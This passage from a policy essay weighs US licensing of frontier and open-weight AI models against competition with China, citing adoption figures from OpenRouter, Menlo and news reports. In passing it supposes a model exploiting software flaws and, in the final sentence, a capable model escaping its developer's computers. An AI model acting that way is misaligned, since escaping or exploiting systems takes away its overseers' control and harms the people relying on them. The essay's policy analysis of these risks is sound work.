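For open models above the threshold, officials could ask how much danger a new release adds to what anyone can already download. Refusing to license a model is pointless if a nearly identical one is available for free. This comparison works better for misuse than for loss of control, because two models with the same skills can behave very differently as agents. Officials could also require the developer to run the model as an online service for six months before publishing it. That would produce a record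 of its behavior and give companies time to fix software flaws it could exploit, but nobody could act on a problem discovered after publication.

### Competition with China

Opponents also argue that an American license would leave Chinese developers free to publish models that American companies then adopt. Such adoption is already widespread. Chinese models handled about 58% of American companies' text on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, in July 2026, up from less than 10% in early 2025, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare prices, so this figure overstates the national share. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's figures leave out the developers' own services, cloud platforms and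 models that companies run themselves.

岳 reports that in Menlo's survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, open-weight models accounted for 19% of the tokens that American businesses used but 4% of their spending on models. Chinese models accounted for 89% of that open-weight spending, or about 3.6% of all model spending.

Spending understates the importance of open models, because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed ones. Companies that run the models themselves may pay the developer nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer. Yet Airbnb uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger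 system could take six months.

All this happened without an American licensing law, mainly because of price, quality and the freedom to customize. Rejecting licensing would not make American models cheaper, but a license that ruled out capable open-weight models could make the gap harder to close. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees want the country to build its own open-weight models and to bar Chinese ones from federal contract work. Congress would have trouble promoting American open-weight models if it also made it illegal to release the best ones.

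The effect of licensing on the American lead depends on whether it delays release or training. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese frontier models were generally thought to be about seven months behind. If every American release came three months later, the lead in released models would shrink to four months and stay there, while the lead inside the laboratories would not change. Delays before training add up. A developer that takes six months to build each generation completes six in three years, but only four if it must wait three months before starting each one. Officials could avoid most of that loss by reviewing the next training run while the developer was still preparing it.

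The American lead is also smaller than the seven-month average in some fields. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that a September model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was five months older. But the committee also found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. Chinese developers can't copy a model's outputs until they have access to it, so delaying American releases would slow them too.

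Congress could apply the same standard to foreign models by forbidding American companies to host or sell unlicensed ones above the compute threshold. Airbnb runs its customized Chinese models on servers in the United States, where such a rule could be enforced. The rule would treat developers more equally, but it would take cheap models away from companies like Lindy and do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights.

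Competition with China weakens the case for a license aimed at misuse more than the case for one aimed at loss of control. If anyone can download a Chinese model that is equally good at hacking, refusing to license an American one prevents few attacks. But a free Chinese model doesn't reduce the chance that a more capable American one will escape from its developer's computers.
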